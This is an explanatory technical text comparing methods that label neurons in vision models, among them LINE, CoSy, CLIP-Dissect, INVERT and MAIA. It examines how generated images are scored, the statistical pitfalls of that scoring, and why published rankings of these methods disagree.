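Describe-and-Dissect fixes its candidate descriptions before generating any images. If "buttons" and "ladybirds" both score well, it can pick one of them but can't go on to try "round shapes". LINE, which Zaigrajew and colleagues first presented in April 2026, uses the scores to decide which descriptions to try next.

LINE starts with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It measures the neuron's average activation on 50 images of each class, then puts the five classes with the highest averages on a scoreboard, together with five random ones for variety. The search then repeats four steps:

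1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the ten descriptions on the scoreboard with their scores, along with a list of its own earlier proposals. It proposes a new description of one to three words.
2. SDXL generates five images from the proposal.
3. The vision model processes the images, and the mean of the neuron's five activations becomes the proposal's score.
4. The proposal joins the scoreboard and another entry leaves.

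One example in the language model's prompt shows the kind of reasoning Zaigrajew and colleagues want. In it, soccer ball, ladybug, dice and dalmatian have high scores, while tree leaf, hammer and envelope have low ones. The sample answer given is "polka dots".

LINE's rule for removing entries keeps some variety on the scoreboard. If the new proposal beats the lowest entry, it replaces that entry. Otherwise it replaces an existing entry chosen at random, with a probability proportional to how far that entry's score is below the best score. The best entry can therefore never be removed this way, but a weak proposal can still get onto the scoreboard and influence the next proposal.

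After ten rounds, the language model receives the three highest-scoring descriptions and tries to name what they have in common. LINE tests this summary in the same way as the other proposals. It then returns the description with the highest score, whether it came from the starting labels, the ten rounds or the summary.

The language model receives only a list of words and numbers about the neuron, never an image, so it depends on the text-to-image model to draw each proposal correctly.

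Zaigrajew and colleagues report one search in full, for a neuron in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The starting scoreboard included "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35, and unrelated entries such as "chocolate sauce" at 0.06.

| Round | Proposal | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
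| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 3, the language model combined the gym equipment with the flat top of the pool table and proposed "weightlifting", which scored far above every starting label. No later round improved on it. In three of the ten rounds, the model proposed "parallel bars", "dumbbell" and "barbell", which were already on the starting scoreboard, even though it was instructed not to repeat earlier descriptions. "Weighted axis" may have scored badly because SDXL couldn't draw it. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for such abstract phrases, the image prompt's wording about lighting and camera angle often affected the picture more than the phrase itself did.

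"Weightlifting" also doesn't explain why pool tables activated the neuron more than dumbbells did. The neuron may respond to recreation rooms in general, or to two separate things. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE tends to follow the highest-scoring path and neglect the others. The summary step is meant to combine the paths, but "table-based exercise" scored lower than either "weightlifting" or "pool table". A phrase that covers two things can be hard to draw, and the resulting image may show neither. For this reason, the authors recommend that people who audit models report the whole scoreboard.

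Choosing the highest of many scores also favours descriptions whose images happened to score well by chance. Suppose ten descriptions are equally good and the neuron's activation varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of five images then has a standard error of 0.45, and the best of the ten means will be on average about 0.7 above the true value. LINE fixes the random seeds, so a description gets the same five images every time. This makes a search easier to reproduce, but scoring a description again won't correct a score that was high by chance. Generating a fresh set for the top two or three descriptions before choosing between them would take only 10 or 15 more images.

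### Rounds, generators and cost

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether ten rounds are enough by running 20 on random neurons from the last hidden layers of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. The best activation rose quickly over the first five or six rounds, then more slowly until about round 15, and improved little after that. Stopping at ten rounds therefore misses some improvement. The summary step supplied about 4% of the final descriptions, even after 20 rounds.

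Extra rounds take a lot of time. On A100 and H100 graphics processors, LINE took 381 to 534 seconds per neuron, depending on the vision model, or about ten to fourteen times as long as Describe-and-Dissect took on an older V100. LINE's larger text-to-image model probably accounts for much of the gap, since the two methods need similar numbers of images: 55 for ten rounds and a summary, and 50 for Describe-and-Dissect. In a timing test on an H100, SDXL needed about eight seconds per image.

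Changing the text-to-image model changes the activations only slightly. On 100 neurons of ResNet-50, the highest activations that LINE reached with FLUX.1 did not differ significantly from those with SDXL (p = 0.80). SDXL reached higher activations than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the most photographic images, while those from FLUX.1 looked cinematic. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose SDXL over FLUX.1 because it is faster and needs less memory.

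*DiffExplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) also search for prompts that activate a neuron. They calculate how to change the prompt by working backwards through the vision model and the text-to-image model, and DEXTER restricts the prompt to actual words. LINE needs only the neuron's activations on finished images, so it can use almost any text-to-image model. However, DiffExplainer's images often activate neurons more strongly, partly through visual artefacts that are hard to interpret.

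### How far LINE gets beyond its starting labels

For an average of 25% of neurons, LINE's language model found a new description that scored higher than the best ImageNet class name. LINE kept the class name for the other 75%.

An earlier version of the paper breaks down the results for 494 neurons. The share of new descriptions ranged from 14% in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to 39% in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. This difference makes sense because ImageNet's class names suit a model trained to recognise those classes but include few names for whole scenes, so the search can add more for a scene classifier.

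Zaigrajew and colleagues also scored a version of LINE that stops before the first round and returns the best starting label. Under CoSy, this version had an average AUC of 0.90 and an average MAD of 3.01, compared with 0.95 and 3.71 for the full search. The two versions performed almost equally in a separate test on photographs. The search finds descriptions whose generated images activate the neurons more strongly, but much of LINE's performance comes from the starting labels.

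This is clearer with fewer starting labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 50 neurons per model, giving LINE a random 10% of the class names. The share of new descriptions rose to as much as 58%, so the language model made up for some of the missing labels. The AUC fell by only 0.02 to 0.06, which they take as a sign that LINE is robust. The MAD fell much more, by 21% to 34%. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the MAD fell from 5.63 to 3.74, while the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.95. The drop in MAD is the better guide because AUC changes little near its maximum, and it shows that ten rounds were not enough to make up fully for the missing labels.

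A search that uses the full list can also do poorly if its starting labels are poor. In a test on features that a classifier uses to recognise bathing caps, LINE described one neuron as "graduation attire", but images generated from that description activated it only weakly. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this partly to starting labels unrelated to the feature, which left the language model without useful clues. Describe-and-Dissect has an advantage with such neurons because its candidates come from images that already activate them. Its captions could give LINE a better starting scoreboard, and LINE could then try descriptions that none of the captions contain.

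## Tests on neurons whose correct description is known

To find out whether a high score means a description is right, researchers need neurons whose correct description they already know. They usually use the output neurons of a classifier, since training ties each one to a named class. If generate-and-score works, "beer bottle" should score high for the beer bottle neuron, and an unrelated name should not.

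### Correct names against random ones

Kopf and colleagues ran this test on four classifiers trained on ImageNet. They picked 50 output neurons at random from each classifier. For each neuron, they used CoSy to score its own class name and a randomly drawn class name as descriptions. The table gives the average scores, with the standard deviation across neurons after the ± sign.

| Model | AUC, correct name | AUC, random name | MAD, correct name | MAD, random name |
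|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.21 | 6.46 ± 2.07 | −0.11 ± 0.79 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.22 | 7.11 ± 1.82 | −0.19 ± 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.23 | 7.74 ± 2.14 | −0.06 ± 0.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 13.12 ± 3.19 | 0.09 ± 1.10 |

Correct names score far higher on average in every model, and random names score close to chance.

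In the rerun with the correct class excluded, the AUC of correct names stayed at 0.98 to 0.99, and random names averaged 0.49 to 0.52. Kopf and colleagues write in the text of their appendix that they removed photographs of the correct class from the controls, but in the caption to the results they write that they left the correct class out of the random draw. They must have changed the controls, because a different random draw couldn't have raised the MADs of the correct names. They may also have changed the draw, but that would have made little difference because a random draw rarely picks the correct class.

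### How well a wrong name can score

The scores for random names vary widely around their averages. If the AUCs for ResNet-18 roughly follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation in the table, about one wrong name in seven scores above 0.7 and one in fifty above 0.9.

Most of this spread comes from differences between the wrong classes, not from sampling noise. Fifty photographs picked at random from the controls would also have an average AUC of 0.5, but with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The spread for random names is about five times as large because 50 images of one wrong class tend to affect a neuron in the same way. For example, the "beer bottle" neuron might activate fairly strongly on nearly all images of wine bottles and weakly on nearly all images of hens. Generating more images wouldn't fix this, since new images of wine bottles would score as high as the old ones.

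An AUC of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence for a description, even though a significance test would easily distinguish it from chance (0.5). A better test would compare the score with the same neuron's scores for a few dozen unrelated descriptions.

The problem is worse for methods that try many descriptions. If a search tried 1,000 wrong names on one neuron, about 20 would have an AUC above 0.9. The MAD separates correct and random names more clearly in this experiment. For ResNet-18, a MAD of 3 is almost four standard deviations above the average for random names, but less than half the average for correct ones.

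Correct names can also get low scores. For ResNet-18, their AUCs average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Since no AUC can exceed 1, a few must be much lower than the rest. For example, 48 scores of 1 and two of 0.54 would give these figures. Ambiguous class names could be one cause. ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine, and a text-to-image model given only that word could draw either.

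### Seeds, prompts and generators

In the ten-seed test on six correct class names, the AUC of five names had a standard deviation of at most 0.0002. The exception was "beer bottle", the only name to score slightly below the maximum, with an average AUC of 0.992 and a standard deviation of 0.0038. SDXL's images of beer bottles also varied more than those of the other five classes.

To choose a prompt and a generator, Kopf and colleagues compared generated images with real photographs of the same class. They used five prompts and two text-to-image models, SDXL and Stable Cascade, and generated 50 images for each of 50 classes. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of generated and real images. The class name follows the text of each prompt.

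| Prompt | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Only the painting prompt does clearly worse than the rest. With SDXL, the close-up prompt scores highest on ImageNet and "photo of" scores highest on Places365, but each leads by only 0.01, while the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.09. On ImageNet, the close-up ties on one of two other similarity measures, and "photo of" scores slightly higher on the other. These figures provide little support for using close-ups for objects and wider views for scenes, though that choice makes sense.

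Stable Cascade is about as good as SDXL by this measure, but its images of a given class are more alike, which is a reason to prefer SDXL. With the close-up prompt on ImageNet, the average similarity between two images of the same class was 0.94 for Stable Cascade and 0.89 for SDXL.

More fundamentally, the comparison is limited by its use of CLIP to measure similarity. A neuron in another model might respond to fine textures that hardly affect CLIP's vectors, so two prompts with equal similarity could still produce different activations.

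### Generated images against photographs

Kopf and colleagues made a more direct check by comparing each neuron's activations on generated images and on photographs of the same class. They did this for 50 output neurons in each of the four classifiers. The median activation was slightly higher on the generated images, by less than one standard deviation. For the "coffee mug" neuron of ResNet-18, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. Generated images therefore seem to be a fair substitute for photographs when testing class names as descriptions of output neurons.

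The evidence for hidden neurons is less reassuring. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* examines the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of InceptionV3, a convolutional network, after training on scene photographs. Labels for 24 of these neurons passed a test on photographs from the web. The test required at least 80% of the photographs of the labelled thing to activate the neuron above a threshold, and these photographs to activate it significantly more than others did. The researchers then took scene photographs containing the labelled objects and used SDXL to generate a counterpart of each from the scene's name and a list of its objects.

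Activation was lower on the generated image in 66% of 890 pairs, with a median drop of 0.70. This drop is large for some neurons, because the median activation on web photographs of the labelled thing ranges from 1.2 for "skyscraper" to 7.1 for "snowy mountain" in the paper's examples.

The same paper also reports a drop in 96% of pairs, but that comparison includes only neurons that were near their maximum on the photograph. Almost any other image would have activated them less, even another photograph of the same kind of scene. The 66% figure doesn't have this problem, but SDXL may have left out some of the listed objects, which would also lower the activation.

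### Near misses

A random class name is usually easy to tell apart from the correct one. For the "great white shark" neuron, for example, only two of the other 999 ImageNet class names are sharks. But labelling methods often propose descriptions that are nearly right.

Suppose this neuron activates more on any shark than on anything else, and most of all on great whites. Only 150 of the 50,000 control photographs show sharks. Images generated from "hammerhead" would therefore activate it more than at least 49,850 of the controls do, which gives an AUC of at least 0.997. Correct names averaged only 0.98 to 0.99, so nobody could tell from this AUC that "hammerhead" is wrong. The MAD would be lower than for "great white shark", but a user who had scored only "hammerhead" would have nothing to compare it with.

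Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, make the same objection to random controls and replace them with images of closely related concepts. If the proposed description is "pembroke", a breed of dog, the controls show other breeds, such as golden retrievers.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, LLaMA 2 13B, names a broader category for the description and then five other members of that category.
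2. For each of these five relatives, it writes two pairs of captions. One caption in each pair includes the described concept without the relative, and the other does the reverse.
3. SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, generates five images from each caption, which makes 50 images of the concept and 50 of its relatives.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the image of the concept activates the neuron more, as in CoSy's AUC.

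For one neuron in a CLIP model, Hoang and colleagues test the description "nfl team merchandise" against related descriptions such as "tennis team merchandise" and get an AUC of 0.984. This is much stronger evidence than the same AUC against random photographs, because it rules out that the neuron responds equally to the merchandise of any sport.

The method depends on good related concepts, and the language model sometimes chooses them badly. For "red sedans" it tends to name "cars" as the broader category, which makes the test too easy, because the useful contrast is sedans of other colours. For "lines" it may offer "rectangles", which contain lines, so a correct description could fail.

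Comparisons with images of related concepts also do little to reveal that a description is too broad. When Hoang and colleagues applied their labelling method to a ResNet-50, the output neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads all received the description "sharks". Images of sharks would probably activate all three neurons more than images of whales and rays, so "sharks" would pass each time. A test would have to compare images of different kinds of shark to find the mistake.

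Some newer scores compare labels with one another in a different way. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) generates images for every label in a candidate list and measures the neuron's mean activation $a(t)$ on the images for each label $t$. The score of label $k$ is

$$\phi(k) = \frac{a(k) - \min_t a(t)}{\max_t a(t) - \min_t a(t)}.$$

The best label gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If "great white shark" has a mean activation of 10, "hammerhead" 9 and the worst label 0, then "hammerhead" gets 0.9. The user can at least tell from a score below 1 that a better label exists, provided that the list contains it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* notes that mean activation alone doesn't measure specificity, but its AUC compares against unrelated images, so "hammerhead" can still score nearly as high as "great white shark".

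*From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of the human brain, gives some idea of how much a stricter contrast can matter. It tests whether brain regions respond to particular concepts, using generated images of each concept and of related scenes that should lack it. Of 260 combinations of concept and person, 160 passed the test of activation on generated images, but only 77 of those, about half, also passed the test of specificity. The proportion may differ for neurons in a vision model. Some failures may also be due to the image generator, since some of the images meant to lack "sky", "reflection" or "lighting contrast" clearly showed it.

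The experiment still missing for vision models would score every ImageNet class name on every output neuron and count how often the name of a closely related class scores higher than the correct one. Generating 50 images for each of the 1,000 names would take about 67 hours at the speed Kopf and colleagues report. The images they already made for 50 classes would be enough for a 50 × 50 table of names and neurons.

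### Neurons built to have a known function

Output neurons also differ from hidden ones because training ties only output neurons to named classes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that many real neurons have no single correct description, because they respond to several unrelated things or to graphical patterns that are hard to put into words. Two groups have therefore built artificial neurons or models whose function is known but takes more than a class name to describe.

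Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built 85 artificial neurons with known descriptions to test MAIA, a system in which the vision-language model GPT-4V runs its own experiments on a neuron. Each artificial neuron is an object detector given a text target, and its activation is the detector's confidence that the target is in the image. Some neurons respond to one thing, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two things, such as trains or instruments, or to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

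Each neuron had descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and human experts. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral images, which made 42 prompts per neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose from these the seven prompts that fit each description best and the seven that fit it least. Images from the best-fitting prompts produced higher average activations for MAIA's descriptions than for MILAN's, and about the same as for the experts'.

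This result ranks the labelling methods but gives less information about the score itself. The neutral prompts in the paper's example, such as a red bus or a field of flowers, are as easy a contrast as random class names. Rott Shaham and colleagues also caution that the comparison is informative only if the labelling methods supply relevant prompts. If all three descriptions of a neuron miss its function, the 42 prompts may all leave it out.

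Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, use a harder contrast. They built 130 object-recognition models, each with a known dependence on some attribute. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute. One detects birds but gives a lower score if the bird is not on a beach. Their system, SAIA, works like MAIA but also tests its own conclusion on generated images and revises it if the test goes badly.

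Their score uses 20 generated images per description, ten that should get a high output and ten that should get a low one. All 20 show the object, but only the first ten have the attribute. The score is the share of images for which the model's output is high or low as predicted. A description such as "birds" can't do well on this test, because both groups contain birds.

Li and colleagues knew the true dependence, so they could also score the true description and use it as an upper bound. SAIA's scores approached this bound as it revised its descriptions, and were clearly higher than those of MILAN-style and MAIA-style methods. Scores were lower for models that depended less strongly on the attribute, so a mediocre score may reflect a weak effect rather than a bad description.

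They also checked whether the higher-scoring descriptions were closer to the truth. GPT-4 read the true description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from a rival method, and picked the candidate closer in meaning to the true one. For models with a strong dependence, it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival. Chance is 50%, so SAIA, the better-scoring method, had a modest advantage. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a generated-image score and a known answer, although it depends on GPT-4's judgement of meaning.

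Ten further models depended on two attributes. Five required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes for four of them. The other five required either one, such as a bench that is wooden or on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes for one of them. The MAIA-style method never found both.

The difference follows from how the test works. If a model needs both wood and a beach to give a high score, and the description mentions only wood, many of the generated wooden benches will be in parks or gardens and get low scores, so the description fails and SAIA keeps looking. If either attribute is enough, all the wooden benches get high scores. Most of the benches made of other materials will not be on beaches, so they get low scores as predicted. The incomplete description therefore passes, and SAIA stops. Li and colleagues suggest a search that looks for further attributes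 after finding one. Another way to find the beach attribute would be to generate benches in many settings without mentioning wood and check for unexpected high scores.

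## How labelling methods rank on hidden neurons

Hidden neurons have no class name to check a description against, so a ranking on them can show which labelling method scores highest, but not which is right most often. Kopf and colleagues published the first such ranking in 2024, together with CoSy. Zaigrajew and colleagues published another in 2026, together with LINE. Both rankings use CoSy's AUC and MAD and share four models, but they order CLIP-Dissect and INVERT differently.

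### The first ranking

Kopf and colleagues compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 random neurons from a late layer of each of six models. CLIP-Dissect could choose from the 20,000 most common English words and the dataset's labels. INVERT returned single labels rather than formulas. The table gives the average AUC ± the standard deviation across neurons.

| Model | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
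|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 ± 0.23 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.93 ± 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 ± 0.23 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 0.89 ± 0.17 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.27 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 ± 0.28 | 0.82 ± 0.21 | 0.85 ± 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.94 ± 0.08 |

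INVERT has the highest AUC on four models and ties with CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-18. MILAN is far behind on all six.

MAD reverses the AUC order of the top two methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, on three models. CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on the ImageNet ResNet-50 (4.98 to 4.62), DenseNet-161 (2.52 to 2.21) and the Places365 ResNet-50 (3.73 to 3.54). It also leads on ResNet-18 (3.85 to 3.23), where the AUCs are equal. On the transformers, both scores put INVERT ahead on ViT-B/16 and CLIP-Dissect ahead on DINO.

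Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's AUC has a standard error of $0.08/\sqrt{50} = 0.011$ and INVERT's has a standard error of $0.06/\sqrt{50} = 0.008$. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.011^2 + 0.008^2} \approx 0.014,$$

so INVERT's lead of 0.01 is less than one standard error. (Both methods describe the same neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison could be more precise.) INVERT's leads on the two Places365 models are also only about one standard error.

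CLIP-Dissect and INVERT differ clearly only on the transformers. INVERT's lead on ViT-B/16 is three standard errors, and CLIP-Dissect's lead on DINO is more than five. None of the three MAD reversals reaches one standard error. However, CLIP-Dissect is ahead in MAD on all four convolutional models, so it may have a small real advantage on them.

DINO learned from images without class labels, which might explain INVERT's poor result. INVERT can return only the names of labelled categories, and neurons that developed without those labels may not match them. But CLIP-Dissect and INVERT tied at 0.76 in the 2026 ranking on DINOv3, a later model that also learned without labels. The tie weakens the explanation without ruling it out, because DINO and DINOv3 differ in size and training data.

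### Early layers and FALCON

Kopf and colleagues also tested 50 neurons from each of the four main blocks of ResNet-18 and from its output layer. They added FALCON, which they could apply only to blocks 2 to 4. Every method scored lower in early layers, more visibly in MAD than in AUC. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored fairly high throughout, while MILAN and FALCON had AUCs of about 0.5.

FALCON was at a disadvantage in this test because it had to describe neurons that it would usually have skipped. In ResNet-18, its usual filters leave only 7 neurons in block 2, 5 in block 3 and 15 in block 4. These were too few for a random sample of 50, so Kopf and colleagues switched the filters off.

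They also compared all the methods on the 27 neurons that pass the filters, and FALCON's MAD was still well below those of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The filters therefore don't fully explain FALCON's low score, though 5 neurons in a block are too few for a reliable average. With its usual filters, FALCON also describes only 15 of the 512 neurons in the last block.

The low scores in early layers have at least two possible causes. Neurons there tend to respond to simple patterns such as colours and edges, but Kopf and colleagues show examples from block 2 in which the methods proposed complex objects. They also suggest that simple patterns are hard to put into words.

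The other possible cause is that simple patterns are common in the control images, which lowers the scores of even a perfect description. In the simplified "sky" example, where a tenth of the controls showed sky, the MAD was 3 and the AUC 0.95. If half of the controls contain the pattern, as might be true of horizontal edges, the MAD falls by two thirds to 1 and the AUC by about a fifth to 0.75, which resembles the pattern in ResNet-18. The descriptions could therefore be equally good in every layer and still score lower in the early ones. Comparing methods within one layer avoids this problem because they all describe the same neurons.

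Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the layer test on five models with up to 100 neurons per layer. LINE was the only method with an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer, including the earliest. They take this as a sign that LINE's search makes up for its poor starting labels, which are names of objects and animals.

However, LINE can get a high AUC in an early layer without finding the simple pattern the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to yellow would activate strongly on generated images of school buses, so "school bus" could score well above 0.8 and still be the wrong description.

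### Why MILAN scores low

MILAN does better than chance on some models, although Kopf and colleagues describe its results as close to random guessing. It averages 0.61 on ResNet-18 and 0.65 on the Places365 ResNet-50, both more than three standard errors above the chance level of 0.5. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, its average of 0.44 is slightly below chance. The scores also vary a lot between neurons, so some of MILAN's descriptions are probably good.

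MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing". Such a phrase may be wrong about the neuron or just hard for SDXL to draw. For "nothing", the prompt would be "realistic photo of a close up of nothing", and it is unclear what a correct image would look like. Kopf and colleagues think the difficulty of drawing these phrases probably contributes a lot to MILAN's low scores.

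They also argue that the difficulty is partly due to MILAN itself, because a description should be understandable to people. This is a fair objection to "similar patterns", since nobody could use that phrase to sort photographs, but a weaker one to "white areas". Anyone can point to the white areas in a photograph, and a neuron could well respond to them. If SDXL draws them badly, a correct and understandable description gets a low score.

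Abstract wording doesn't always lead to a low score. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that CLIP-Dissect tends to choose abstract concepts, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic" in a ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect still scores far higher than MILAN. This may be because "bibliographic" suggests a particular kind of picture, such as shelves of books, while "white areas" could appear in a picture of almost anything.

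Three checks would help to separate wrong descriptions from badly drawn ones:

- People could look at the generated images without seeing any activations and judge whether they show what the description names. A low score would count against the description only if they do.
- Researchers could use photographs instead of generated images for the phrases that allow it. Broden has labels for colours, so it could supply photographs with marked white regions. If "white areas" scored well on those and badly on SDXL's images, the generator would be at fault.
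- Researchers could build an artificial neuron whose activation is the share of white pixels in an image, then score "white areas" on it with CoSy. The description would be correct by construction, so a low score could come only from the images or the scoring.

The third check takes the least work because it needs no annotators or new photographs. It would also work for other simple properties, such as stripes or dark corners.

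### The 2026 ranking

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on 100 neurons from a late layer of each of six models. They left out MILAN and FALCON. Each cell shows the average AUC, then the average MAD.

| Model | Training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.97 / 4.76 | 0.90 / 3.42 | 0.85 / 2.16 | 0.77 / 1.97 |
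| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.93 / 3.77 | 0.89 / 3.63 | 0.80 / 1.85 | 0.85 / 3.16 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.97 / 5.28 | 0.87 / 3.56 | 0.88 / 2.81 | 0.85 / 3.40 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.94 / 4.27 | 0.89 / 3.69 | 0.84 / 2.04 | 0.84 / 2.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.94 / 2.12 | 0.74 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 1.05 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M (not public) | 0.94 / 2.05 | 0.76 / 1.12 | 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.62 / 0.47 |
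| All | | 0.95 / 3.71 | 0.84 / 2.74 | 0.82 / 1.81 | 0.76 / 2.06 |

LINE ranks first on every model by both scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested its lead over each rival with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the methods neuron by neuron. The lead was significant in 35 of the 36 tests. The exception is its lead over CLIP-Dissect in MAD on the Places365 ResNet-18 (p = 0.15).

The order behind LINE varies by model. By AUC, CLIP-Dissect is second on both ResNet-18s and the Places365 ResNet-50, while INVERT is second on the other ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The two methods tie on DINOv3. Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest overall AUC but a higher overall MAD than INVERT.

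The overall figures put Describe-and-Dissect at a disadvantage because they include results affected by a bug. Zaigrajew and colleagues found the bug in the part of its code that crops images for transformers, and it affected the results for ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. On the four convolutional models alone, Describe-and-Dissect does about as well as INVERT by average AUC (0.83 against 0.84) and better by average MAD (2.82 against 2.22). LINE averages 0.95 and 4.52 on these four models, so the bug doesn't explain its lead.

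Zaigrajew and colleagues blame cropping in general for the weak results of Describe-and-Dissect. They argue that crops can be hard to recognise, so the captioning model produces broad phrases such as "various perched creatures". They point out that FALCON, which also uses crops, did badly under CoSy too.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Describe-and-Dissect uses crops on every model, yet its AUC is 0.77 on the ImageNet ResNet-18 and 0.84 or 0.85 on the other three convolutional models. Running it with and without crops on the same neurons would test this directly.

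### Why the two rankings disagree

Both rankings include CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on four shared models, and the AUC is lower in the second ranking for all eight combinations of method and model.

| Model | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2024 | INVERT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
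| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

INVERT's drop is too large to be explained by the two studies using different random neurons. On ResNet-18, the drop from 0.93 to 0.85 is almost four times its standard error of about 0.02. INVERT's other three drops are each more than three standard errors. CLIP-Dissect's drop is this clear only on the ImageNet ResNet-50.

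The most important known difference is the vocabulary. CoSy's comparison had added ImageNet and Places365 class names to the methods' usual lists, which raised the methods' scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this and removed the names. CLIP-Dissect then had only its 20,000 common words, which include few exact names such as "great white shark". INVERT lost the scene names, which probably explains much of its drop on the Places365 ResNet-50, since a list of ImageNet classes has no "kitchen" label for a neuron that responds to kitchens.

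The removal shouldn't have hurt INVERT on the ImageNet models, though, because its usual list already contains all 1,000 ImageNet class names. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that they gave INVERT those names, but the INVERT labels in their example figures are mostly broader categories, such as "white goods", "bird of prey", "public transport" and "anseriform bird" (the group including ducks and geese).

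INVERT's minimum-coverage setting could have caused this. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, so with any higher minimum INVERT would have had to reject every class name and choose among the broader categories. For a neuron that responds mainly to washing machines, the label "white goods" would also produce images of fridges and dishwashers, which would lower the AUC and probably the MAD even more. INVERT's MAD did fall, from 3.23 to 2.16 on ResNet-18 and from 4.62 to 2.81 on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Whatever the cause, the 2026 scores seem to be for a version of INVERT that rarely used its most specific labels.

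Other differences probably matter less. ResNet-50 has more than one published set of weights, so the two studies may not have tested exactly the same network. CoSy's code also reuses any images that already exist and doesn't reset the random seed between descriptions, so the order of the descriptions affects which images SDXL makes. This can change a single neuron's score, but the effect should mostly average out over 100 neurons.

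INVERT's result also depends on how many labels it may combine, which both rankings limited to one. When Zaigrajew and colleagues allowed formulas of up to three labels and wrote them out in words for the image prompt, INVERT's overall AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.88 and its MAD from 1.81 to 2.25. Its AUC was then higher than CLIP-Dissect's on five of the six models, though CLIP-Dissect still had the higher overall MAD.

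Whether CLIP-Dissect or INVERT ranks higher therefore depends on the vocabulary, the length of the labels and the choice between AUC and MAD. A test of which matching rule is better would need to use the same list of words for both methods, but the two methods had different lists in both rankings.

### The advantage of optimising the score

A labelling method has an advantage if it chooses descriptions by maximising the same quantity that the test measures. Kopf and colleagues give this warning about INVERT, which maximises AUC. The advantage is indirect, because INVERT calculates AUC on labelled photographs rather than generated images, but maximising AUC still favours labels whose images activate a neuron consistently over labels with a few images that activate it very strongly.

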